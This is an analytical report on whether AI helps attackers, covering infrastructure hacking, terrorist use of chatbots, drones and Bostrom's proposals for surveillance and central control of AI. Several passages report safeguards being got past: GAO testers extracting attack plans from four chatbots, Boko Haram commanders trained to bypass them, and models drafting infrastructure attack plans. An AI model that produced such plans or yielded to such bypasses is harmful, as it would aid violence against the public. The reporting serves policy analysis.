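In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a larger test of AI's industrial knowledge. It gave ten models information about simulated water and power facilities and asked them to plan attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

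These percentages are much higher than Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower, but Frenos judged written plans, while AISI's models had to carry out every step. Some of the plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker wouldn't have. Frenos also said its study did not show that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

A model's general ability did not reliably predict its score. Three models that the researchers counted among the most advanced scored only 17.9% to 31.9%, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın karanlık yüzü* (2026). Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused to help. If open-weight models scored low because they lack the skill, people who have to rely on them are still well behind, but if the models refused, users could remove the safeguards that made them refuse.

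NTV points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected data and commands, so even a badly planned attack that fails may interrupt an important service. AI could therefore cause accidents by encouraging people who don't know what they are doing. Some machinery may also be easier to attack than a power station because it is less protected. Yeni Şafak mentions a recent French case in which hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires. If that report is accurate, hackers can already cause physical damage, though on a small scale.

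In August 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and others warned of an "active threat" to a widely used kind of industrial controller (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Unidentified hackers were looking for controllers exposed to the internet and using AI to write programs for attacking them. The agencies warned that such attacks could damage equipment and cause safety incidents. They described reconnaissance and preparation, which are a serious sign of intent but not a successful attack.

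### A contest in repairing software

AI can also remove the flaws that attackers exploit. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test how well AI can do this without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including some that hospitals and other critical services depend on. In the August 2025 final, described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven teams each received $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of access to AI models. They could not intervene while their systems ran for about 143 hours.

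A system earned points for proving that a flaw existed and more points for repairing it, but lost some of those points if it was slow. The organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs, so a repair that blocked one attack but not a slightly different one could fail.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. Early news reports of the final gave lower figures, 77% and 61%, because DARPA had mistakenly counted 70 planted flaws. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

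No single system matched this result, so a hospital that used only one of them would probably miss more. The penalty for wrong submissions was also small. A team lost only 6% of its points on a task if half its submissions were wrong, but a real software project would have to spend time on every false report.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java but none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop. The sample is small, and the systems had repaired planted flaws about equally well in both languages. But a lot of the software in operating systems and industrial equipment is written in C, so the gap could be important if it persists.

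After the successful repairs, the systems still had to be put to use in critical infrastructure. DARPA and a partner agency offered another $1.4 million in prizes for this work. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that teams could collect the money only by showing that they had done it.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic began offering managed access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through its Project Glasswing programme. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

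Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got the most visible benefit. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser. Mozilla employs programmers who know the code, and most users' browsers update automatically, so it could use early access to protect users fairly quickly.

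A closed model may refuse to help a defender who doesn't have special access, as happened to Hugging Face when it investigated its July break-in. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. This could solve the problem for a security company that has already registered, but a hospital that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for someone to check its credentials.

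### How many flaws get repaired

AI now finds software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. The best public data comes from Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and keeps a running count of the results.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May 2026 and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 repairs, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, maintainers repaired an average of 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported 149. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived.

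Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share in May. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it, so the count is probably too low. Finally, maintainers, often volunteers, were already overloaded with poor AI-written reports, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason can't explain much of the shortfall by November. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have been repaired more than five months later. This calculation is approximate because Anthropic later removed duplicates from some of its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

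The low share of repaired flaws may be less alarming if many of the flaws are minor. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. By May, maintainers had repaired 14% of the flaws rated high or critical, compared with 6% of all the flaws, which suggests they were repairing the serious ones first.

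Garrity also found discrepancies in Anthropic's records. The summary gave 421 repairs at a time when the detailed ledger listed 202. He works for a company that sells information about software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can compare the two numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier was also uneasy about the figures, and complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Even so, most of the reported flaws probably do remain open, since Anthropic has little reason to understate the number of repairs.

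Companies repair their own software faster. Anthropic says businesses using its Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they controlled the code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

### Organisations that install repairs late

Anthropic's count of 629 covers repairs that maintainers have released, which may be far more than the number that most users have installed.

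The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage a delay in installing repairs can do. Microsoft had released a repair for the Windows flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused losses of more than $4 billion, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. The attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Investigators blamed North Korea for the attack.

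Well-funded organisations can still fail to repair a flaw after being warned about it. In March 2017 the American government told the credit agency Equifax about a serious flaw in software it used. Equifax alerted its staff and repaired most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it and took records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice them. Years earlier, an audit had criticised how it handled repairs.

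Some organisations have fewer security resources than Equifax, which had a security department. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those with old software, few security staff and slow repairs. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

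The paper argues that many of these organisations have been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them. Skilled hackers are scarce, and many can earn a comfortable living legally. Suppose a criminal has a one-in-ten chance of extorting $5,000 from a small clinic. The attack would earn him $500 on average, which doesn't justify $2,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. If AI can do the same work for $50, he makes an average profit of $450 and has a reason to attack every clinic he can find.

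This economic protection never applied to people who want to cause harm for its own sake. They were more likely to lack the skill, and AI reduces that obstacle too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that AI may make attackers harder to identify, and so harder to deter, because investigators often recognise hackers by their habits and reused tools.

Finding more software flaws may also make organisations that are slow to install repairs less safe for a while. Epoch AI found a spike in publicly disclosed flaws at 21 major software organisations, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it. An organisation that takes months to install repairs is exposed to a growing list of flaws that attackers can read about.

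### Which defenders can keep pace

CSET concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in hacking, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. It thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers if AI reliably takes over work that now overwhelms defenders and if they keep up with newly discovered flaws. They could then also slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a second person to approve any large transfer of data, so that an attacker's AI would gain little from its speed.

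But CSET says this advantage is far from guaranteed. AI gives defenders a larger and more complicated set of systems to protect, and the AI programs may have flaws of their own. If a hospital gave one AI assistant control of its records, building and equipment, that assistant would be a very attractive target.

CSET mainly considers what AI could help defenders do, while *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* considers what ordinary organisations are likely to do. Their conclusions are compatible because the organisations that meet CSET's conditions are mostly large and rich.

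| Defender | Who repairs the software | How quickly repairs are installed | Can it keep pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | Its own paid programmers, often with early access to AI | Quickly, where updates are automatic | Yes, for its current products |
| Large bank or power company | Its suppliers and its own staff | Fairly quickly, except on old equipment | Probably |
| Volunteer open-source project | A few people in their spare time | Depends on everyone who uses the code | Not without more help |
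| Small firm, hospital or small-town water utility | Its suppliers | Often late | Not on its own |

The flaw model, in which defenders eventually run out of flaws to repair, is therefore most realistic for a company like Mozilla. A small organisation gets some of the same protection if it buys modern software that updates itself. A small water utility with a twenty-year-old control system gets much less, because the manufacturer may no longer exist and the utility can't restart the system without interrupting the water supply.

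Water is a particular worry because the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most are small and have no IT department. Hammer cites a 2024 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic federal security requirements. If bringing each system up to standard cost $50,000, the total would be $2.5 billion. A national government could easily pay that, but a town of 2,000 people might struggle to pay for its own system.

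The head of Dragos said that American law requires power companies to secure their operational technology, that the companies pass the cost on to customers, and that this has raised standards across the country. The same rule would be harder on small water utilities, which have fewer customers to share the cost, so they would probably need public money or a larger utility to run their security for them.

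A utility can also protect itself without repairing every flaw. It can change factory passwords, disconnect its controllers from the public internet and have staff practise running the pumps by hand. None of this requires AI, and manual operation still works when an attacker has found a flaw nobody else knows about.

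## Drones, explosives and homemade guns

For someone who wants to hurt people, guns and bombs are simpler and more dependable than hacking a water utility. They accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian. Some attackers now ask chatbots about these weapons, but in the best-documented cases they already had skill, helpers or an organisation behind them, and nobody has measured how much the AI helped. AI may matter more for drones, because it can let one person control many of them.

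### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the explosives he had loaded into the truck went off. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy supplies and how to get a phone without identifying himself. The sheriff called his use of ChatGPT a "game changer". OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

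A Special Forces soldier could probably have found the same information with a search engine, so ChatGPT may only have saved him time. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did not damage the hotel, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (2025). He had written that he did not intend to kill anyone else, so the low toll doesn't show that the AI's advice was poor.

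In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Three days after that research, Daniel Park, who shared his views, came to stay for two weeks, and the two allegedly ran experiments in a garage. Prosecutors accused Park of supplying materials for the bomb. Park died in federal custody the month he was arrested, KIRO 7 reported, so the case never went to trial.

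Bartkus was a longtime rocket builder who was good at assembling explosive devices, according to law enforcement sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). The chat records show that he asked an AI for help, but they don't establish whether he needed it.

Bartkus's motive is more worrying than his use of AI. "They don't believe people should exist," an FBI official said of the two men. Bartkus was also willing to die, which puts him close to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. His attack injured only four people because he had no weapon more destructive than a car bomb.

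It is harder to judge whether AI made a difference in a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. Byman and Subrahmanian write that Indian investigators reportedly accused the main suspect of using both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. If he did, the videos alone might have taught him enough.

### What former Boko Haram members describe

The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria, where the jihadist group Boko Haram has fought the government since 2009. *God has helped us, and so will AI*, published by the University of Cambridge in July 2026, draws on the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich's 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, the former members told her that foreign Islamic State fighters had introduced the group to AI in about 2023. The foreign fighters supplied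 laptops and paid subscriptions, and taught selected commanders how to get past the chatbots' safeguards. Both Boko Haram factions then set up AI units to advise other fighters.

The former members said they had used chatbots to plan raids, learn to use weapons, design bombs and adapt drones. One of them, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI had helped them learn that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

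An experienced officer could have taught them the same thing. The foreign trainers may have done so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the trainers who brought them. Boko Haram had also been at war for about 14 years, and had fighters and captured weapons, before it used any AI. The insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people, many of them before ChatGPT existed.

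Premium Times found no platform records or forensic evidence in the study to confirm the interviews. Juelich cautions that former members believed AI improved the group's abilities, but she cannot tell whether it measurably did. With 27 people interviewed across two factions, it is fairly safe to conclude that the group used AI, but not that AI made it deadlier.

DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has also used AI to help modify its drones. Other researchers have seen extremists on messaging channels sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

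| Case | What AI reportedly supplied | What the attackers had without it |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Answers about explosives and purchases | Special Forces background and public information |
| Palm Springs | Research on explosions | Practical skill and an alleged supplier |
| Delhi | Some instruction in making a device | Online videos |
| Boko Haram | Advice on tactics, weapons and planning | Thousands of fighters, captured arms and foreign trainers |

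These cases are a poor guide to how much AI helps complete beginners, because beginners who ask a chatbot for help and then fail or give up rarely make the news.

### More attackers, more harm or less chance of arrest

Safeguards do not reliably stop people from getting this kind of help. In spring 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four at first refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026)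 reports that three in five failed, though one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model.

Neither result measures uplift. GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. A less capable person might therefore have done worse with the same answers.

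*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that the publication Militant Wire saw "a notable rise" in 2025 in incidents where extremists used AI to prepare attacks. This rise would probably have happened even if AI were useless to them, because hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots at about the same time. To show that AI creates attackers, researchers would need to find a rise in the total number of attacks, or more attacks by people who previously lacked the ability to carry them out.

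As for the harm each attack does, Byman and Subrahmanian expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Terrorists tend to stick with methods that work, since a failed experiment can kill them or expose their group. Many untrained attackers fail because of stress, inexperience or bad organisation, which a chatbot can do little to fix.

Even a modest increase in attackers' success rate leads to more deaths if attempts are common. Suppose 200 people a year attempt an attack in some country, the police stop half of them, and a quarter of the rest succeed. That makes 25 successful attacks. If AI raises the success rate of those who aren't stopped to 35%, there are 35 successful attacks. To bring the number back to 25, the police would have to stop about 64% of attempts instead of half.

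AI might help them do that. Byman and Subrahmanian think it can spot suspicious purchases and connect scattered records, though it will also flag innocent people. An attacker who consults a company's chatbot also leaves a record. But investigators in Las Vegas and Palm Springs used such records only after the explosions. None of the three men was under police surveillance beforehand, and the Las Vegas sheriff told reporters he didn't believe anyone could have flagged Livelsberger's prompts, according to Scripps News. As with biological weapons, a chatbot may also replace an accomplice who would have talked to the police.

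### Homemade guns

Designs for 3D-printed guns have been online since 2013, so an AI that explains them adds little to what is already public. It might help a beginner understand a mistake, as it might in a laboratory, but nobody has published a trial measuring this.

Where shops sell guns legally, a homemade one usually gives an attacker no extra power. Its main attraction is the lack of a serial number, which makes it hard for police to trace. American police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 homemade guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Most of this growth came before the public had capable chatbots. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that requires sellers of many gun-making kits to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds.

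Homemade guns matter more in countries with strict gun laws. In 2022 a man in Japan, where private guns are rare, killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had built. In 2019 a man with homemade guns attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, on Yom Kippur. He couldn't get through the door and his weapons kept jamming, but he killed two people outside. AI advice that made such weapons more reliable could lead to more deaths. But one gunman can only shoot people near him, and police arrested both men on the day of their attacks.

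### What autonomy adds to a cheap drone

A small attack drone normally needs a trained pilot, who flies one at a time. Autonomous software takes over part of the pilot's work, such as navigating or following a moving object, so the pilot needs less skill and one person can supervise several drones.

In November 2025 Ukrainian and Russian forces were both using drones that could lock onto a target with an onboard camera, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that developers in Russia had used its chatbot, Claude, to build software for a swarm of coordinated attack drones. They had loaded it onto real hardware for simulations before Anthropic banned their accounts. This is far from giving an individual a working weapon, but it suggests that such software won't stay confined to large arms companies.

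A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance of alerting the police, deliberately or by accident. If 50 drones need 50 operators, the chance that at least one alerts the police is 92%. If each operator can manage ten drones, the plot needs five people and the chance falls to 23%. People still have to buy, store and arm the drones and move them into place, and software doesn't help much with that.

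### Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 cheap drones to attack air bases deep inside Russia. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps ten. Even at $2,000 each, the drones would have cost $234,000 in total, a tiny fraction of the price of one strategic bomber. Russia no longer builds some of the types of aircraft it lost.

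But a government planned the operation. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, spent about 18 months on it. It smuggled the drones into Russia, ran a logistics base there, gathered intelligence on the air bases and got its people out before the attack. President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator. Ukrainian officials also said AI took over steering some drones when they lost their signal. A lone attacker could buy a few of the same drones, but would have none of the intelligence, forged paperwork or trained pilots.

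Large military aircraft parked in the open are also unusually good targets for a small drone, because a little damage can ruin a very expensive machine. The strike was a severe financial and military loss for Russia, but it is not evidence that 117 drones could kill thousands of people.

### The cost of stopping a drone

A cheap drone can give the attacker an advantage by using up an expensive missile, but this depends on the drone and the defence. Published cost estimates for a long-range attack drone of the Iranian Shahed type range from $20,000 to $50,000. The table compares the cost of one shot from each of three defences with the cost of a $35,000 drone.

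| Defence | Approximate cost per shot | Compared with a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times as much |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 | About a twelfth |
| British DragonFire laser | £10, not counting the laser itself | Almost nothing |

If a $3,000 interceptor drone hits one time in three, the defender needs three on average and spends $9,000, which is still about a quarter of the price of the attacking drone. The defender is worse off against the small drones that an individual is likely to use, because a basic one costs about $500, a sixth of the price of a single interceptor.

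However, each shot is often a small part of the total cost, because defenders need equipment and trained staff everywhere an attack might happen. Before the 2026 World Cup, the American government awarded $250 million for counter-drone work, mainly to the states hosting matches. That would be about $3.2 million for each of the 78 matches in the United States, though the money also covered other events and police can keep using the equipment. No government could spend that much on every small event, such as a school sports day.

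Defenders in a city also can't use everything an army can.

| Method | Use over a crowded city |
|---|---|
| Detecting drones with sensors, cameras or radar | Usable, although buildings block the view and most drones are harmless |
| Finding and arresting the operator | Usable, but often too slow to stop the flight |
| Taking over the controls and landing the drone | The safest way to stop one, but not possible with every model |
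| Catching the drone in a net | Usable at short range around a fixed site |
| Jamming radio signals | Only with care, because it can disrupt other equipment |
| Lasers and microwave weapons | Rarely suitable yet, because of the risk to aircraft and electronics |
| Guns and missiles | A last resort, because bullets and wreckage fall on people |

The law has also restricted defenders. Until December 2025, only a few American federal departments could legally disable a drone. Congress then extended that power to state and local police who complete federal training.

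### What would turn a police problem into a catastrophe

Drones can strain the police without hurting anybody. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport on and off for about 33 hours and disrupted roughly 140,000 people's journeys. The police arrested two innocent people and never found a culprit. If such incidents happened every week, airports would need permanent defences and the police would have less time for other crimes.

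Attacks with these weapons are still very far from threatening civilisation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the deadliest act of home-grown terrorism in American history was the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. It would take about 600 bombings of that size to kill 100,000 people, and about seven million to kill 15% of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold. A bomb or a bullet does its damage once, and the next attack needs new materials and usually a new attacker, so police have time to respond. States survived dynamite for the same reason. These weapons are easy to get but not destructive enough to count as a Type-1 vulnerability.

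This reassurance could be weaker for drones used in large numbers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Nautilus, imagines three people sending ten million tiny armed drones against New York, of which only 5% or 10% need to find a target. At an invented price of $100 each, those drones would cost $1 billion, which almost no individual could afford. But 10,000 drones would cost $1 million, and if 5% of them each killed one person, 500 people would die. At the same rate, a million drones would cost $100 million and kill 50,000 people.

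| Drones | Cost at $100 each | Deaths if 5% kill one person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 | $1 million | 500 |
| 1 million | $100 million | 50,000 |
| 10 million | $1 billion | 500,000 |

A few people could move down this table only if reliable software replaced almost all the pilots, factories produced armed drones in enormous numbers, and the attackers got hold of them. Militaries are already working on the first two. The third could happen if a government supplied a militant group, thieves robbed an army depot, or, as Russell feared, companies sold such drones as freely as guns.

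An attacker could also do more harm with a few drones by targeting a site that holds chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Byman and Subrahmanian consider attacks on these sites an immediate risk. There are far fewer of them than schools or stadiums, so governments can afford to protect them permanently.

Elsewhere, the supply of armed drones is probably easier to control than the software that flies them. Someone can copy a program in seconds, but a factory that makes a million weapons or a warehouse full of them is hard to hide. Governments could ban private sales of armed drones, guard military stocks and require dealers to report very large orders of ordinary drones. A determined person could still arm a few drones at home, and the police would have to treat him much as they treat a bomber now.

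## When central control of AI would be needed

Society can survive police missing an occasional bomber, but if one person could start a pandemic that killed millions, even one miss would be unacceptable. Governments would have to decide whether to rely on their defences, restrict who gets powerful AI, or use AI to watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks before they happen.

### Restricting AI and watching people

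Restricting access to AI and using AI to watch people are separate policies, though people often treat them as a single proposal. An authority could control who may build or use powerful models by inspecting chip factories and data centres, without learning anything about most citizens. To watch people with AI, it would need access to cameras, microphones or private messages, and it could do this even in a country where anyone may download any model.

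Scott Alexander complains about this confusion in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He is defending Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would regulate AI chips together. Critics called it a "global panopticon", although most of its rules apply to chip makers, data centres and AI developers. Plan A would even reduce one kind of surveillance, because it calls for consumer AI services not to keep users' data. Companies currently monitor their users. After a mass shooting killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided not to.

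Alexander is not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, the same group's earlier scenario. But he is right that inspecting a data centre is different from inspecting a citizen. The difference shrinks as AI gets cheaper. If training a dangerous model takes a huge data centre, inspectors have a limited number of buildings to visit, but if a home computer is enough, they have to look inside homes.

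### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. He thinks halting all invention would be unrealistic, and catastrophic if it succeeded. Delaying particular technologies can give people more time to find a defence, but it doesn't solve the problem if nobody ever finds one. Changing motives would have to work on almost everyone.

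Bostrom finds similar gaps in narrower measures. Censors can hide a discovery, but someone else can rediscover it. Restrictions on materials work well against some weapons, but not against those whose ingredients are in every home. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom would still begin with measures like these. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for every laboratory, so that none would need its own machine. But he expects such measures to cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

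The remaining options are policing and governance. Whether police could stop every attacker in time depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from innocent activity.

Global governance is necessary because one careless country could endanger all the others. If a single release of a disease could kill billions, every state would have to prevent it. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The global authority he has in mind could be quite narrow, with the power to prevent catastrophes but not to settle ordinary disputes. A single dominant superpower could in theory serve as that authority.

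He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while the danger might emerge from a scientific article and a careless blog post, leaving only days or hours to respond. One solution is to build the system early and barely use it, though he accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

### The price of the High-tech Panopticon

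Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard could see into every cell. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and forward anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. In a milder version, only people on a list of suspects would wear the tags.

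He writes that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the equipment would cost. Whether the total is below 1% depends on how GDP is measured, which he doesn't specify. Economists can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. The table uses rounded world totals.

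| | 2019, when the paper appeared | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.7 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Total cost at $140 each | $1.08 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
| Share of GDP at market exchange rates | 1.2% of $88 trillion | Just under 1% of $120 trillion |
| Share of GDP at PPP | 0.8% of $135 trillion | About 0.6% of $210 trillion |

In 2019 the claim was therefore true at PPP but slightly false at market exchange rates. It is now true on both measures, though only just at market rates. Market rates are better for comparing spending on cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, while PPP is better for the wages of local officers.

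The system would also be harder for poor countries to afford than for the world on average. A country with a GDP of $1,000 per person would have to spend 14% of its GDP on the system. The argument requires every country to take part, so rich countries would have to pay for the poor ones.

False alarms could make the system much more expensive. If the AI flagged each person once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the system would need about 770,000 full-time officers worldwide. If it flagged each person once a week, it would need 40 million, and paying them $20,000 each would take more than two-thirds of the budget. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but this too depends on the AI being accurate.

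### Five conditions for central control of AI

The Panopticon would use AI, but it wouldn't restrict anyone's access to it. Central control of AI means control by one authority, or a few acting together, over who may build or use powerful AI. The case for it needs five conditions, which are this reference's own synthesis of the arguments about attackers, diffusion and defence:

- A few people with AI could cause harm that society cannot absorb.
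- Defences would arrive only after the capability had spread.
- Narrower controls, such as checks on materials, would fail.
- Governments could actually keep the AI away from attackers.
- The controller would be less dangerous than the attackers.

Central control of AI is the best answer only if other measures would fail and control would keep the AI from attackers. If society can absorb the harm, police can deal with it. If defences can be ready in time, money is better spent on them. If checks on materials would prevent an attack, they would intrude on fewer people than restricting AI, which millions use for ordinary work. If attackers can get the AI anyway, control burdens everyone else without protecting anyone.

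A simple comparison shows what the condition about the controller requires. Let r be the extra yearly chance of a disaster that AI gives attackers, e the share of that risk that control would remove, and c the yearly chance that the controller causes something equally bad. Control reduces the total danger only if

e × r > c

Righetti's estimates imply that an AI able to teach laboratory skills would add about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic. If central control removed half of that added risk, the yearly risk from the controller would have to be below about 0.4%, or roughly 4% over a decade, for control to reduce the overall risk. Nobody has measured the risk from the controller, so people who agree about the risk from attackers can still disagree about whether central control is needed.

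How much harm society can absorb is partly a matter of judgement. Bostrom's 15% threshold is far higher than the point at which most governments would act. The threshold should also depend on the remedy. Checking the identity of people who ask for dangerous biological help restricts freedom only slightly, so a moderate risk could justify it, but it would take a much greater danger to justify a state monopoly on AI.

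### Easy nukes and a pathogen that needs suppliers

Bostrom's thought experiment, in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, meets several of the conditions for central control, but it is a poor argument for controlling AI. A pathogen that an attacker can make only with DNA ordered from a supplier is closer to the real situation.

| Condition | Easy nukes | Pathogen that depends on screened suppliers |
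|---|---|---|
| Society cannot absorb the harm | Yes, if hundreds of cities are at risk | Possibly, if the disease spreads widely |
| Defences come too late | Yes, since nothing protects a city from a hidden bomb | Probably, since vaccines and cleaner air take longer than the diffusion lag |
| Controls on materials fail | Yes, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere | Not if nearly every supplier screens its orders |
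| Governments can keep the AI from attackers | Yes, but this helps only until people learn the secret | Only until an open-weight model has the ability |
| The controller is less dangerous | Depends on the controller | Depends on the controller |

Once people know how to make the easy bomb, they don't need AI, so the danger would remain even if a government confiscated every AI chip in the world. Controlling AI would help only before the discovery, and only if AI was likely to make it. After the discovery, the government would need something like the Panopticon. The most famous example in this debate therefore supports watching people rather than restricting AI.

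AI supplies knowledge of the pathogen but not its DNA, so governments should first make screening of DNA orders work, which requires nearly complete coverage. If each supplier independently catches 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who tries five suppliers has a 41% chance of getting at least one order through, unless an early refusal leads to an investigation. If unscreened machines for making DNA became common, this control on materials would fail, and the argument for restricting AI would become much stronger.

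Governments that wait for clear proof that screening has failed may lose the chance to control the AI, because people might already have downloaded a capable enough model. This is the best reason to prepare controls before they are necessary, though it doesn't show that governments should use them yet.

On present evidence, hacking and drones don't meet the condition about harm, because neither has come close to killing on the scale of a pandemic.

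### From managed access to a state monopoly

Proposals for controlling AI range from vetting a model's users to allowing only the state to own models. Broader proposals require more of the world to cooperate, and every proposal becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

| Design | What it controls | Who enforces it | How cheaper training weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Use of one company's model | The developer | A competitor can train an equivalent and sell it to anyone |
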